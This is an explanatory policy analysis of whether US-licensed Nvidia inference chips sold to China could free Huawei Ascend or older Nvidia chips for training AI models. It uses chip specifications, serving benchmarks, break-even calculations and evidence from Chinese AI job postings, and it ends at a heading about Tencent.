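# Whether Imported Nvidia Inference Chips Free Chinese Accelerators for AI Training

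## What is claimed about imported chips and Chinese training?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, chiefly to slow Chinese companies in building the most capable AI models. Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market in these chips, responded with chips weak enough to fall under the limits but still good at running existing models. Some analysts argue that selling these chips to China still helps Chinese companies build new models. They argue that the companies can use the imported chips to answer users' requests and switch the chips that previously did this to training.

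Suppose a company owns ten chips and uses six to answer users' requests and four to train its next model. It then buys three imported chips, each able to answer as many requests as one of its existing chips. It uses the imports to answer requests and moves three older chips to training. This raises its training capacity by three quarters, from four chips to seven, although the imported chips do no training themselves. If the number of requests stays the same, the gain stops after six imports, because all the older chips are then used for training.

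### Training, inference and the chips

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, which are words or other small units of text. Post-training covers the later stages, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, and is usually called "serving" when the requests come from users. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that training and inference require. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs.

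Training and inference put different demands on an accelerator. In training, the chips repeatedly compute the model's output, measure the error, work backwards to find how each parameter should change, and update the parameters. Large models need thousands of chips doing this in step, which is why, as TechSpot explains, developers want dense clusters with fast connections between the chips. Inference requires only the first of these steps. Venkat Somala explains in *Ban the H20* that a model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chip must fetch from memory a stored record of all the text so far. With long texts, the speed of the answer depends less on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can therefore be good for inference even if it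 is a poor choice for training.

Nvidia's H20 is such a chip. Nvidia designed it to comply with the Biden administration's export rules, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire*, and it outperforms the much more powerful H100 on some inference work. The older H800 is a slightly modified H100 that Chinese firms could buy until the US government restricted it in October 2023. The H200, released in March 2024, is the flagship of Nvidia's Hopper generation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that developers still use it widely for both training and inference. It has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

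The main Chinese alternatives are the Ascend chips from Huawei, the telecommunications company. The successor to the Ascend 910B, the 910C, joins two processors in one package, and Huawei intends it for both training large models and inference, according to the Brussels think tank ECIPE. The Ascend 950 is the generation after the 910 series.

The argument that imported inference chips free other chips for training matters most for the H20 and similar chips. A company that buys H20s has good reason to use them for serving, so any large gain in pre-training has to come from other chips. A buyer can put H200s straight into a training cluster, so the argument applies only to those it chooses to use for serving.

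### Which chips would the imports release?

The claim relies on fungibility, which means that one resource can substitute for another, so a gift tied to one use frees resources for a different use. In the standard example, a foreign aid donor pays for a hospital that the government would have built anyway, and the government spends its own money on something else. Chinese companies pay for their Nvidia chips, so the comparison with a gift is loose, but the same reasoning applies. The US government can influence how a buyer uses a chip by weakening the chip's arithmetic, but this gives it no influence over how the buyer uses its other chips.

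The claim has two versions, which differ over which chips become available for training. In one, the imports free up accelerators made by Huawei and other Chinese companies. A company that serves its users on Huawei's Ascend chips would move that work to Nvidia H20s and train on the Ascends.

Several publications say that importing American chips frees up Chinese ones. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* warns that Nvidia sales are "freeing up Huawei's scarce compute". CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* expects Chinese chips to be less needed inside China once American ones arrive. Anton Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* says that each H20 releases one comparable Huawei chip. But all three expect the released chips to go abroad. Asia Society and Leicht worry that Huawei will export chips in competition with American suppliers, and CFR worries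 that Chinese companies will fill their overseas data centres with Chinese hardware. Chips that Huawei sells to foreign customers would not train models for Chinese labs. The three publications therefore support the claim that imports can release domestic chips, but leave open whether Chinese companies would train on them. Leicht also thinks China is unlikely to prioritise exporting its chips while it still struggles to meet demand for inference at home, so the release would be some way off.

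In the other version, imports let China move better Nvidia chips it already holds from inference back to training. Leicht calls this the "total compute view" and writes that H20 exports could help by "freeing up smuggled training chips that currently have to be used to service inference". He doesn't endorse the argument, but includes it in an essay reconstructing the best case for selling H20s to China, as a reply that an opponent of the sales might make.

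How large this effect could be depends on which Nvidia chips are already in China. Most are H800s and H20s, with tens of thousands of more powerful chips that were probably smuggled in, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Replacing one H20 with another frees a chip that is no better at training than the new one, so the relevant chips are the H800s and the smuggled ones. Some of those are already used for training, so importing inference chips would not free them. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote in December that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, relied on smuggled Nvidia chips to continue training its models.

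Somala describes the same mechanism as Leicht, but with older chips already in China in place of newly imported H20s. Chinese firms bought large numbers of GPUs in 2023 to build models, and many of these chips fell idle when the firms gave up. Companies can serve openly available models on this scattered older hardware and so "preserve limited high-quality compute for model development". This weakens the case that imports are needed to free better chips for training, because a company with enough old chips to serve its models may already have moved its best ones to training.

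TechSpot reports that Chinese firms still favour Nvidia's chips for training and increasingly use domestic ones for inference. Imports could therefore plausibly free domestic chips, since many of them are serving users, but firms that prefer Nvidia's chips for training may not want to train on domestic ones. H800s and smuggled chips can certainly train models, but there may not be enough of them still serving users, and the legal supply of H800s ended in 2023.

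"Total compute" also has a broader meaning, which is easy to confuse with the claim about released chips. Leicht uses it for a policy of keeping all of China's computing power below some threshold, whatever the chips are used for. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* similarly adds the H200s that US rules would allow into China to the country's projected supply for 2026, and calculates that total processing power would rise by more than 250 percent. The House committee also called "aggregate computing power" the engine of progress in AI. Adding chips up this way assumes they are fungible, because a unit of processing power counts the same in an H200 as in an Ascend. The total also doesn't show how much training takes place, since the company in the example goes from ten chips to thirteen whether it moves three of them to training or none.

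Many opponents of the sales do not rely on the argument that imported chips free Chinese ones for training. In a July 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), twenty former officials and policy experts objected that H20s would directly advance China's frontier models, use up scarce manufacturing capacity, support the Chinese military and weaken export controls. Jason Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*, feared that China would deploy AI on a much larger scale, not necessarily that it would develop more advanced models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that an H20 can do part of the training work itself, because developers now use inference to generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning. That argument could hold even if imported chips did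 not free Chinese ones for training.

### The US licensing decisions

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed with its quarterly results, and sales stopped. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia announced in July that the government had assured it of licences. President Trump approved sales of the H200 on 8 December 2025, on condition that the government receive 25 percent of the revenue (Wang and Delach, *Acceleration or Autonomy?*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into regulation from 15 January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and less advanced chips. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped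 shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China without giving a reason (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

### What must hold for the claim to be true

Five conditions have to hold together before an imported chip adds to training by releasing another.

- Chips are scarce. A company that could buy all the training chips it wanted would gain nothing from releasing one. Chinese AI companies themselves describe the shortage of chips as the critical bottleneck to their progress, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), and the Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive to the effect that export bans, and not money, are the company's problem.

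- The released chips were serving. An import cannot release a chip that was already training, and a chip that stood idle was available all along.

- The company can move them. A training run needs many chips on one fast network, while serving works well on small groups in different places. Somala cites a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, An Lin, who observed that many supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs in China are collections of disconnected chips. Ownership can get in the way too. If a cloud company's chips become free and the laboratory that wants to train is a different firm, the two have to agree on a lease.

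- The chips can train. They need enough arithmetic, fast enough connections and software reliable enough for a run that may last months. This is mainly a question about Ascends and other domestic accelerators.

- New demand does not take up all the extra serving capacity. If the company in the example has users waiting, it may put its three imports to work for them and leave the six older chips where they are, and then it still trains on four. Asia Society describes a company in roughly this position. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of the earlier daily number, because demand had overwhelmed its servers. That is good evidence that chips are scarce, but it also suggests that Zhipu would have used at least the first imported chips to admit more customers.

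## How much training capacity could one imported chip release?

In the example of the company with ten chips, each imported chip handled as many requests as the chip it replaced, and every released chip went to training. Real chips do not replace each other one for one. Nvidia's H20 has about a fifth of the arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C but a quarter more memory bandwidth, so one H20 may replace more than one 910C at some tasks and only a fraction of one at others.

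### Reading prompts and writing answers

A model first processes the prompt, many tokens at once, and then generates its answer one token at a time. These stages are called prefill and decode. In both, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory before calculating with them, but it does far more calculation per fetch during prefill than during decode.

Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. If each parameter is stored in one byte, a chip writing a single answer does about two operations for every byte it fetches. A chip reading a 1,000-token prompt can use the same byte for all 1,000 tokens, so it does about 2,000 operations per byte. Training is closer to reading, because the chips process many tokens together.

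A chip's balance point, in operations per byte, is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Work that needs more operations per byte than this is arithmetic-limited, so a chip with faster arithmetic finishes it sooner. Faster arithmetic does not help work below the balance point, which is bandwidth-limited. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates a balance point of about 74 for the H20 and about 590 for the H100 and H800, using 8-bit numbers.

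Liu considers a model with DeepSeek-V3.2's design running on 16 H20s. Writing 64 answers at once takes about 11 operations per byte, well below the balance point of any of these chips, so the H20's slow arithmetic matters little. Reading prompts takes roughly 1,000 operations per byte, so slow arithmetic limits the H20's speed. Liu estimates that 16 H20s need at least 256 milliseconds to read an 8,000-token prompt, compared with about 38 milliseconds for H100s.

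Bandwidth-limited work leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Somala puts utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic that does useful model calculation, at about 10 percent when a GPU generates tokens and 30 to 50 percent in training. Extra arithmetic capacity can therefore add little speed when generating tokens. In a test in LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a server with eight H20s reached 271 tokens per second writing one answer at a time, while the best reported figure for Nvidia's much newer B300 was 384. The B300 was 1.4 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the H20's memory bandwidth and about 46 times its peak arithmetic in the number formats used.

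However, companies rarely generate one answer at a time. They batch requests so that one fetch from memory serves many answers, and each added request raises the number of operations per byte. With a simple model and 8-bit numbers, an H20 reaches its balance point at about 37 simultaneous requests and an H800 at about 295. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so chips running them reach the balance point at larger batches. Past its balance point, the H20 loses its advantage in writing answers.

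### Four chips compared

The table gives peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). The balance points would be twice as high with 8-bit numbers, because these chips do 8-bit operations twice as fast.

| Chip | Arithmetic (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Balance point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
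| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 96 | 37 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 80 | 295 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 141 | 206 |
| Ascend 910C | about 752 | 3.2 | 128 | 235 |

*Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) list the same specifications for the H20 and H800. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) lists only 756 teraflops and 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth for the H800, probably because it describes a weaker version of the chip. In its test against the B300, LMSYS used another version of the H20, which has 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth that works out at about 4.8 terabytes per second.

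The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) confirms the H200's bandwidth but reports that copying a large block of data reaches only 86 to 90 percent of it.

The 910C's arithmetic speed is less certain because it comes from indirect evidence. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports how many tokens the chip processes per second and how many per teraflop. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1,504 teraflops for 8-bit numbers, or 752 for 16-bit. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a system of 384 of these chips about 300,000 teraflops, or 781 each. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates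 in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more bandwidth than the 910C, which implies 749 teraflops and 3.2 terabytes per second for the 910C. Epoch AI also puts the 910C's bandwidth at 3.2 terabytes per second, based on its being twice the 1.6 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR. The estimates of arithmetic speed differ by about 4 percent, too little to affect any result below.

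### How the newest Nvidia chips compare with Huawei's

According to a leaked transcript of a DeepSeek investor meeting in July 2026, founder Liang Wenfeng said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. Ryan Cunningham, who writes the newsletter Machine Yearning, tested this four-to-one ratio in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (2026). He concluded that one Nvidia GB300 equals about three to five Ascend chips in inference but eight to ten in training.

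Cunningham also modelled inference on 16,000 Ascend chips running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In theory, they could process 6.9 trillion tokens a day, which Cunningham lowered to between 3.1 and 4.8 trillion to allow for downtime and uneven demand. In a public benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day. Per chip, that is about 1.1 billion for the GB300 and 190 to 300 million for the Ascend, so one GB300 matches 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends. Cunningham warns that the benchmark used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia. A separate model of the Ascend 950DT, a version of the 950 with faster memory, gives a ratio of 2.9 to 3.3.

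Measured speeds roughly agree. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 9,087 output tokens per second for each GB200, the GB300's predecessor, with prompts of 2,000 tokens. The figure rises to 13,386 when the chip does part of the work in 4-bit numbers, which the 910C does not support. Zuo and colleagues measured 2,360 on the 910C with prompts of about the same length, so the GB200 was 3.9 times as fast without 4-bit numbers and 5.7 times as fast with them.

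The training estimate starts from a ratio of about five to one between the two chips' raw arithmetic speeds in the same number format. Cunningham then allows for incomplete utilisation and lost time. Huawei has reported utilisation of about 30 percent in a carefully tuned run on some 6,000 Ascend chips. Failures and restarts also take up time, and Cunningham assumes that training on one large Chinese cluster progressed during only 40 to 75 percent of the elapsed time.

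Cunningham leaves the full calculation to a companion article, and the training ratio is harder to confirm than the inference ratio. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a pre-training run on Nvidia B300s reached 21 percent of a 2,250-teraflop peak, or about 470 teraflops per chip. An Ascend 910C at 30 percent utilisation would deliver about 226 teraflops before any downtime, so the ratio for that run would be only about two. A more experienced laboratory would get more from a B300, especially if it trained in 8-bit numbers. Even so, a ratio of eight to ten requires Nvidia clusters that run well and Huawei clusters that lose a lot of time.

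### The calculation

Four quantities determine how much training an imported chip makes possible when a company uses it for serving.

- The *serving ratio* is the serving output of one import divided by that of the chip it replaces.
- The *release fraction* is the share of the import's serving output that takes over existing work, as opposed to meeting new demand.
- The *usable share* is the share of released chips that the company can actually put to work in a training run.
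- The *training ratio* is the training output of one import divided by that of the chip it replaces. It matters when the company considers training on the import instead.

If a company imports N chips and serves with them, then

released chips in training = N × serving ratio × release fraction × usable share.

Multiplying this by the training output of one released chip gives the gain in training capacity. In the ten-chip example, every factor was one, and the gain stopped once no serving chips were left to release.

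The company could instead train on the imports directly, which would add N × training ratio, measured in chips of the older kind. Serving with the imports adds more training capacity only if

release fraction × usable share > training ratio ÷ serving ratio.

The right-hand side is the break-even point. Economists will recognise this as comparative advantage. What counts is whether the import is relatively better at serving than at training, and it may be worse than the older chip at both. Taking memory bandwidth as the measure of serving and peak arithmetic as the measure of training for the first two pairs, and Cunningham's estimates for the third, gives these results:

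| Import and the chip it replaces | Training ratio | Serving ratio | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 for Ascend 910C | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| H200 for Ascend 910C | 1.32 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| GB300 for Ascend | 8 to 10 | 3 to 5 | 1.6 to 3.3 |

With H20s, a company gains by using them for serving once about one sixth of the possible release turns into training. With H200s, almost all of the possible release must turn into training. For the GB300, the break-even share is more than the whole release, so the company should always train on the GB300s and serve on the Ascends. This last result depends on Cunningham's training ratio. With the ratio of about two from the Beam run, the break-even share would fall to between 0.4 and 0.7.

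The H200's result is also less certain than the table suggests. Zuo and colleagues report 1,943 output tokens per second for the 910C and 2,172 for an H100, only 1.12 times as many. The H200 should do better than the H100 because its memory is faster, but if its serving ratio were also 1.12, its break-even point would be 1.17 and serving would never be the better use. A result attributed to DeepSeek's researchers suggests a larger gap, with the 910C performing 60 percent as well as the H100. CFR uses that figure as evidence about training, whereas Somala describes it as a test of inference. If Somala is right, the H100's serving ratio would be about 1.67, and the H200's break-even point would fall below 0.8. In either case, a buyer gains little by serving with H200s to free 910Cs, and CFR expects Chinese companies to use H200s mainly for training.

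Normal progress in chips raises the break-even point. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) finds that 16-bit arithmetic speed has doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth has doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A new Nvidia chip therefore improves on older ones more for training than for generating answers, so its owner does best to train on it and serve users with the older ones. The H20 reverses this pattern because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed but kept its memory fast.

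### One hundred thousand H20s

Suppose Chinese companies import 100,000 H20s and use them all for serving, which they previously did with 910Cs. At a serving ratio of 1.25, with each H20 replacing 1.25 of the 910Cs, the imports release 125,000 910Cs. If all of these go into training, they provide a peak of about 9.4×10^19 operations per second. Training directly on the H20s would provide about 1.5×10^19, so the released 910Cs add more than six times as much.

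If only 30 percent of the H20s' output replaces existing work and companies can use half of the released chips for training, the number of 910Cs that move to training falls to 18,750. These values are illustrations, not estimates. The 910Cs would have a combined peak of about 1.4×10^19 operations per second, slightly less than the H20s' own peak, because 0.3 × 0.5 is 0.15 and the break-even point is 0.16.

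Cunningham estimates that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, needed about 10^25 operations to pre-train its LongCat 2.0 model. At 30 percent utilisation with no interruptions, the full release would supply that much computation in about four days. The partial release would take 27 days, and the H20s alone would take 26.

Even when the two routes add the same training capacity, a company has a reason to prefer using the H20s for serving, because training on them brings no new customers. In the partial case, 70 percent of the H20s' output goes to new demand, which is as much serving as 87,500 910Cs could do.

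A single company may run out of chips to free for training long before it has bought 100,000 H20s. If DeepSeek served its users on all 16,000 of its reported Huawei accelerators, and they were 910Cs, 12,800 H20s would be enough to replace them. Further H20s would add training capacity only if DeepSeek trained models on them directly. The limit is much higher for China as a whole, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 alone, though not all of them serve users.

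### The H20's measured serving speed

A serving ratio of 1.25 rests on the assumption that memory bandwidth alone determines how fast a chip serves. Published tests give a much lower ratio. Zhang and colleagues report that when Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, each chip generates 675 tokens per second if every user must receive a token at least every 50 milliseconds, and 423 if the limit is 30 milliseconds. Zuo and colleagues ran the same model on 910Cs and measured 1,943 and 974 tokens per second per chip under the same limits. By these figures, an H20 generates tokens at 0.35 to 0.43 times the rate of a 910C.

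The tests differ in ways that may favour Huawei. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, used 160 chips on a very fast network to generate answers, while Ant Group used groups of 16. They also assumed that 70 percent of the system's guesses at the next token would be right, which affects the speed. However, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 tokens per second for the 910C with somewhat shorter texts. The H20 also does poorly against Nvidia's H800. DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 tokens per second on each H800, according to Zuo and colleagues, so an H20 does about 0.36 as much work despite its faster memory.

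Batching explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues found that arithmetic limits the H20 once batches become large. For Ant Group's arrangement, with texts of 8,000 tokens, Liu calculates that generating one more token for each of 64 requests takes about 3 milliseconds of arithmetic and 15 milliseconds of memory traffic. The arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of requests, but most of the memory traffic does not, because the chips fetch the parameters once for the whole batch. If both trends continue, Liu's figures suggest that arithmetic overtakes memory traffic at about 390 requests, or 24 per chip. The H20 does compare better in Ant Group's 30-millisecond service, which runs 12 requests per chip, than in its 50-millisecond service, which runs 32.

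DeepSeek's models make the problem worse for the H20. Somala notes that they compress the stored record of earlier text by more than 90 percent, which reduces the demand on memory, so arithmetic becomes the limit for short and medium texts. The H20 does best with very long texts and with small batches, where Somala reports it produces up to 20 percent more tokens per second than an H100. But a company serving many users cheaply will usually prefer large batches.

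For a chatbot with many users, then, a ratio of 0.35 to 0.43 is a better assumption than 1.25, although better software could change the ratio. LMSYS reports that engineers raised the H20's output on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip without changing the hardware. With the measured ratios, 100,000 H20s release at most 35,000 to 43,000 910Cs, and the break-even point rises from 0.16 to between 0.45 and 0.57. The partial release, at 0.15, adds only about a quarter to a third of what the H20s would add by training directly.

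### Changing the other assumptions

Longer prompts reduce the training capacity each H20 can release, because on paper an H20 reads prompts at only a fifth of the 910C's speed, though it writes answers 1.25 times as fast. If a company's 910Cs spend half their time reading prompts and half writing answers, replacing one takes 0.5 ÷ 0.2 + 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2.9 H20s, so each H20 replaces only about a third of a 910C. If the work were all prompt reading, the serving ratio would equal the training ratio, the break-even point would be one, and using H20s for serving would add no more training capacity than training on them directly.

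The company can avoid most of this loss by running the two stages on separate groups of chips, as Ant Group and Huawei both do. Its 910Cs could read the prompts while its H20s write the answers, which would keep the serving ratio high but release only half of the 910Cs. The company would also have to pass the stored record of each prompt from a Huawei chip to an Nvidia chip, and the two makers use different software and number formats. Reusing earlier results also reduces the work of reading. Zuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek's servers had already processed 56 percent of the prompt text they received.

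In the published tests, the mix of reading and writing hardly affects how the H20 compares with the 910C. Ant Group's H20s read about 2,060 tokens per second each, and Huawei's 910Cs read 5,655. The H20 therefore read at 0.36 times the 910C's speed, which is close to the ratio for writing.

The calculation so far assumes that H20s and Ascend 910Cs use the same share of their peak arithmetic throughput in training. If the 910C manages only half the H20's utilisation, each released chip adds half as much training capacity and the break-even point doubles, to 0.31 with the bandwidth-based serving ratio. With the measured ratio of 0.35, it rises to 1.13, so a company would do better to train on the H20s even if it could use every released 910C.

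A gap of this size is plausible. Prompt reading is the part of serving that most resembles training, and DeepSeek-R1 needs about 74 billion operations for each token it reads. At the measured speeds, the H20s used about 51 percent of their 8-bit peak and the 910Cs about 28 percent. The H20 has slow arithmetic and fast memory, so it spends less time waiting for data, which helps to explain the difference. Training adds the backward calculation and much more communication between chips, so the gap may not be exactly the same there.

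H20s might also take over serving from H800s. Measured by bandwidth, one H20 replaces 1.19 H800s, so 100,000 H20s would release H800s with a combined peak of 1.2×10^20 operations per second. The break-even point is then 0.13, but it rises to 0.41 if one H20 replaces only 0.36 H800s, the measured serving ratio. The usable share should be much higher than for Ascends, because Chinese companies have already trained large models on H800s. If that share were close to one, a release fraction above about 0.4 would be enough to break even at either ratio. The number of H800s still serving users is the tighter limit.

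The table shows what 100,000 H20s add in each case. Training directly on them would add 1.5.

| Released chip and assumption | Serving ratio | Added by full release (10^19 operations per second) | Added when 15 percent turns into training | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, bandwidth ratio | 1.25 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 910C, measured, 50-millisecond limit | 0.35 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
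| 910C, measured, 30-millisecond limit | 0.43 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 910C, half its time spent on prompts | 0.34 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 910C, half the H20's utilisation | 1.25 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| H800, bandwidth ratio | 1.19 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| H800, measured | 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The figures are peak speeds, except that the row for lower utilisation halves the 910C's output.

### Which assumptions matter most

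The gain is the product of several factors, so halving any one of them halves the result. Uncertainty about the 910C's specifications could change the result by a few percent, and uncertainty about its utilisation could change it by a factor of about two. The serving ratio could be 0.35 or 1.25, depending on batch size, text length and software quality, which changes the result by a factor of more than three.

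The release fraction and the usable share could each be almost anywhere between zero and one, though neither extreme is likely for China as a whole. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training a DeepSeek-V4 model on 910Cs, so some released chips are certainly usable. The waiting customers at Zhipu suggest that the release fraction is well below one. Whether H20s add more to training by releasing other chips or by being used for training directly depends more on these two shares than on the chips' specifications.

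For an export decision, the relevant comparison is with no imports. A buyer that wants more training capacity can use imported chips either for training or for inference that frees Chinese accelerators, whichever adds more. If it can build a working training cluster from H20s, 100,000 of them add at least 1.5×10^19 operations per second at peak, even if they free no Chinese accelerators.

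## Which chips train and which serve in China today?

Chinese companies mostly train their largest models on Nvidia chips and serve many of their users on domestic ones. This weakens the argument that imports free Chinese chips for training, because companies may not want to train on the freed chips.

Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China's AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025) presents using domestic chips for inference and Nvidia's for training as the practical course for China. Domestic chips are good enough for high-volume inference, which gives their makers a market, while China is furthest behind in training. The speeds that Zuo and colleagues report support the same division. Huawei's Ascend 910C generates about 5 percent more tokens per second than Nvidia's H800 but has only three quarters of the H800's peak arithmetic speed, so a company that owns both does best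 to serve with the 910C and train on the H800.

Domestic makers now hold more than 50 percent of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models, Li reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026), published in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head have gained most. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) describes a Bloomberg Intelligence survey in which 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies expected to raise the domestic share of their accelerator budgets from 30 to 46 percent within a year. These companies probably run models more often than they train large ones, so their spending can shift to Huawei without any change in the chips that DeepSeek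 or Alibaba train on.

### Evidence from job postings

In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI looked for evidence of what the leading developers use each kind of chip for. In June 2026 they collected the open positions at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, ByteDance, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Programming Nvidia's chips requires knowledge of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, while Huawei's chips require different tools, so the skills listed in a posting can show which chips a team uses.

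The researchers' best guess is that Chinese developers use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. They think developers may also use them to post-train large models and to train small ones. For example, Z.ai advertises that it trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips. That model has 16 billion parameters, which the researchers think is probably 10 to 100 times fewer than Z.ai's largest models have.

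Wu and colleagues caution that job postings cannot show how far a company has moved away from Nvidia, because that would require figures on the company's computing power and how it is used. An advertisement for a CUDA engineer looks the same whether the company has a thousand Nvidia chips or a hundred thousand. The postings also contained nothing about computing power rented abroad, which matters a great deal for training. The finding is best read as an informed judgement about which uses are common.

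If companies already post-train large models on domestic chips, imported inference chips could free more domestic chips for that work, even if companies never use domestic chips for pre-training.

The job postings also show that Moonshot was hiring people to buy cloud computing, and that Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek were all recruiting for their own data centres. A developer that rents its serving chips would need the cloud company's agreement to train on them. Z.ai earned 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure. If a bank replaces the Huawei chips that run its copy of a Z.ai model, the freed chips belong to the bank.

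### DeepSeek

Cunningham compared the capacity of DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei accelerators with customer demand. From the company's estimated revenue and published prices, he put demand from business customers and software developers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, counting both input and output. The accelerators could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to V4-Flash. This lighter version of DeepSeek's V4 model handles an estimated 70 percent of the company's traffic from AI agents.

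On these figures, serving the paying customers would take between a fifth and nine tenths of the fleet. Serving the free chatbot would take an additional, unknown share. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training.

DeepSeek said in April 2026 that it had optimised V4 for Huawei's chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done some of the training on Huawei's Ascends, but it is not known which stage. Cunningham finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware, and thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

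If DeepSeek imported H20s for serving, the imports would free Huawei Ascends, and the company would probably use most of these for post-training. The imports would free few Nvidia chips if the Ascends already do most of the serving. In 2025 DeepSeek served its users on H800s, and any of that work that has since moved to Ascends has freed H800s without imports.

This could change with DeepSeek's next major model, which the company will train on Huawei chips, according to an AFP article in The Straits Times. If that includes pre-training, Huawei Ascend chips freed from serving would be the kind the main training run needs.

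### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides the best evidence that a large Chinese company still serves models on Nvidia chips. Wu and colleagues found a ByteDance job posting for an engineer to speed up its main inference system using CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's library for inference on its own chips. Another ByteDance posting gave priority to applicants with experience of Ascend and Cambricon chips, for both inference and training, so the company is also preparing to use domestic hardware.

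The posting doesn't identify the Nvidia chips or their location, and both affect which chips imports could free for training. Imported H20s could usefully free H800s in China, but freeing other H20s wouldn't be useful. Chips that serve foreign users from data centres abroad would be hard to combine with a training cluster in China.

Alibaba designs its own accelerators through T-Head. In September 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). On an earnings call on 19 November, he said that T-Head's current chips could already support training even the largest models (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gives it a reason to describe the chips favourably.

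Wu also said that T-Head would increase production in 2027 or 2028, and that Alibaba would then have better control over how quickly it develops new models. His account suggests that Alibaba has suitable training chips but too few of them. If he is right about their quality, the claim fits Alibaba better than any other company. An imported chip that took over serving from a T-Head chip would free a chip that Alibaba is willing to train on, and the total gain would depend on how many T-Head chips are serving users.

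### What Tencent told its investors

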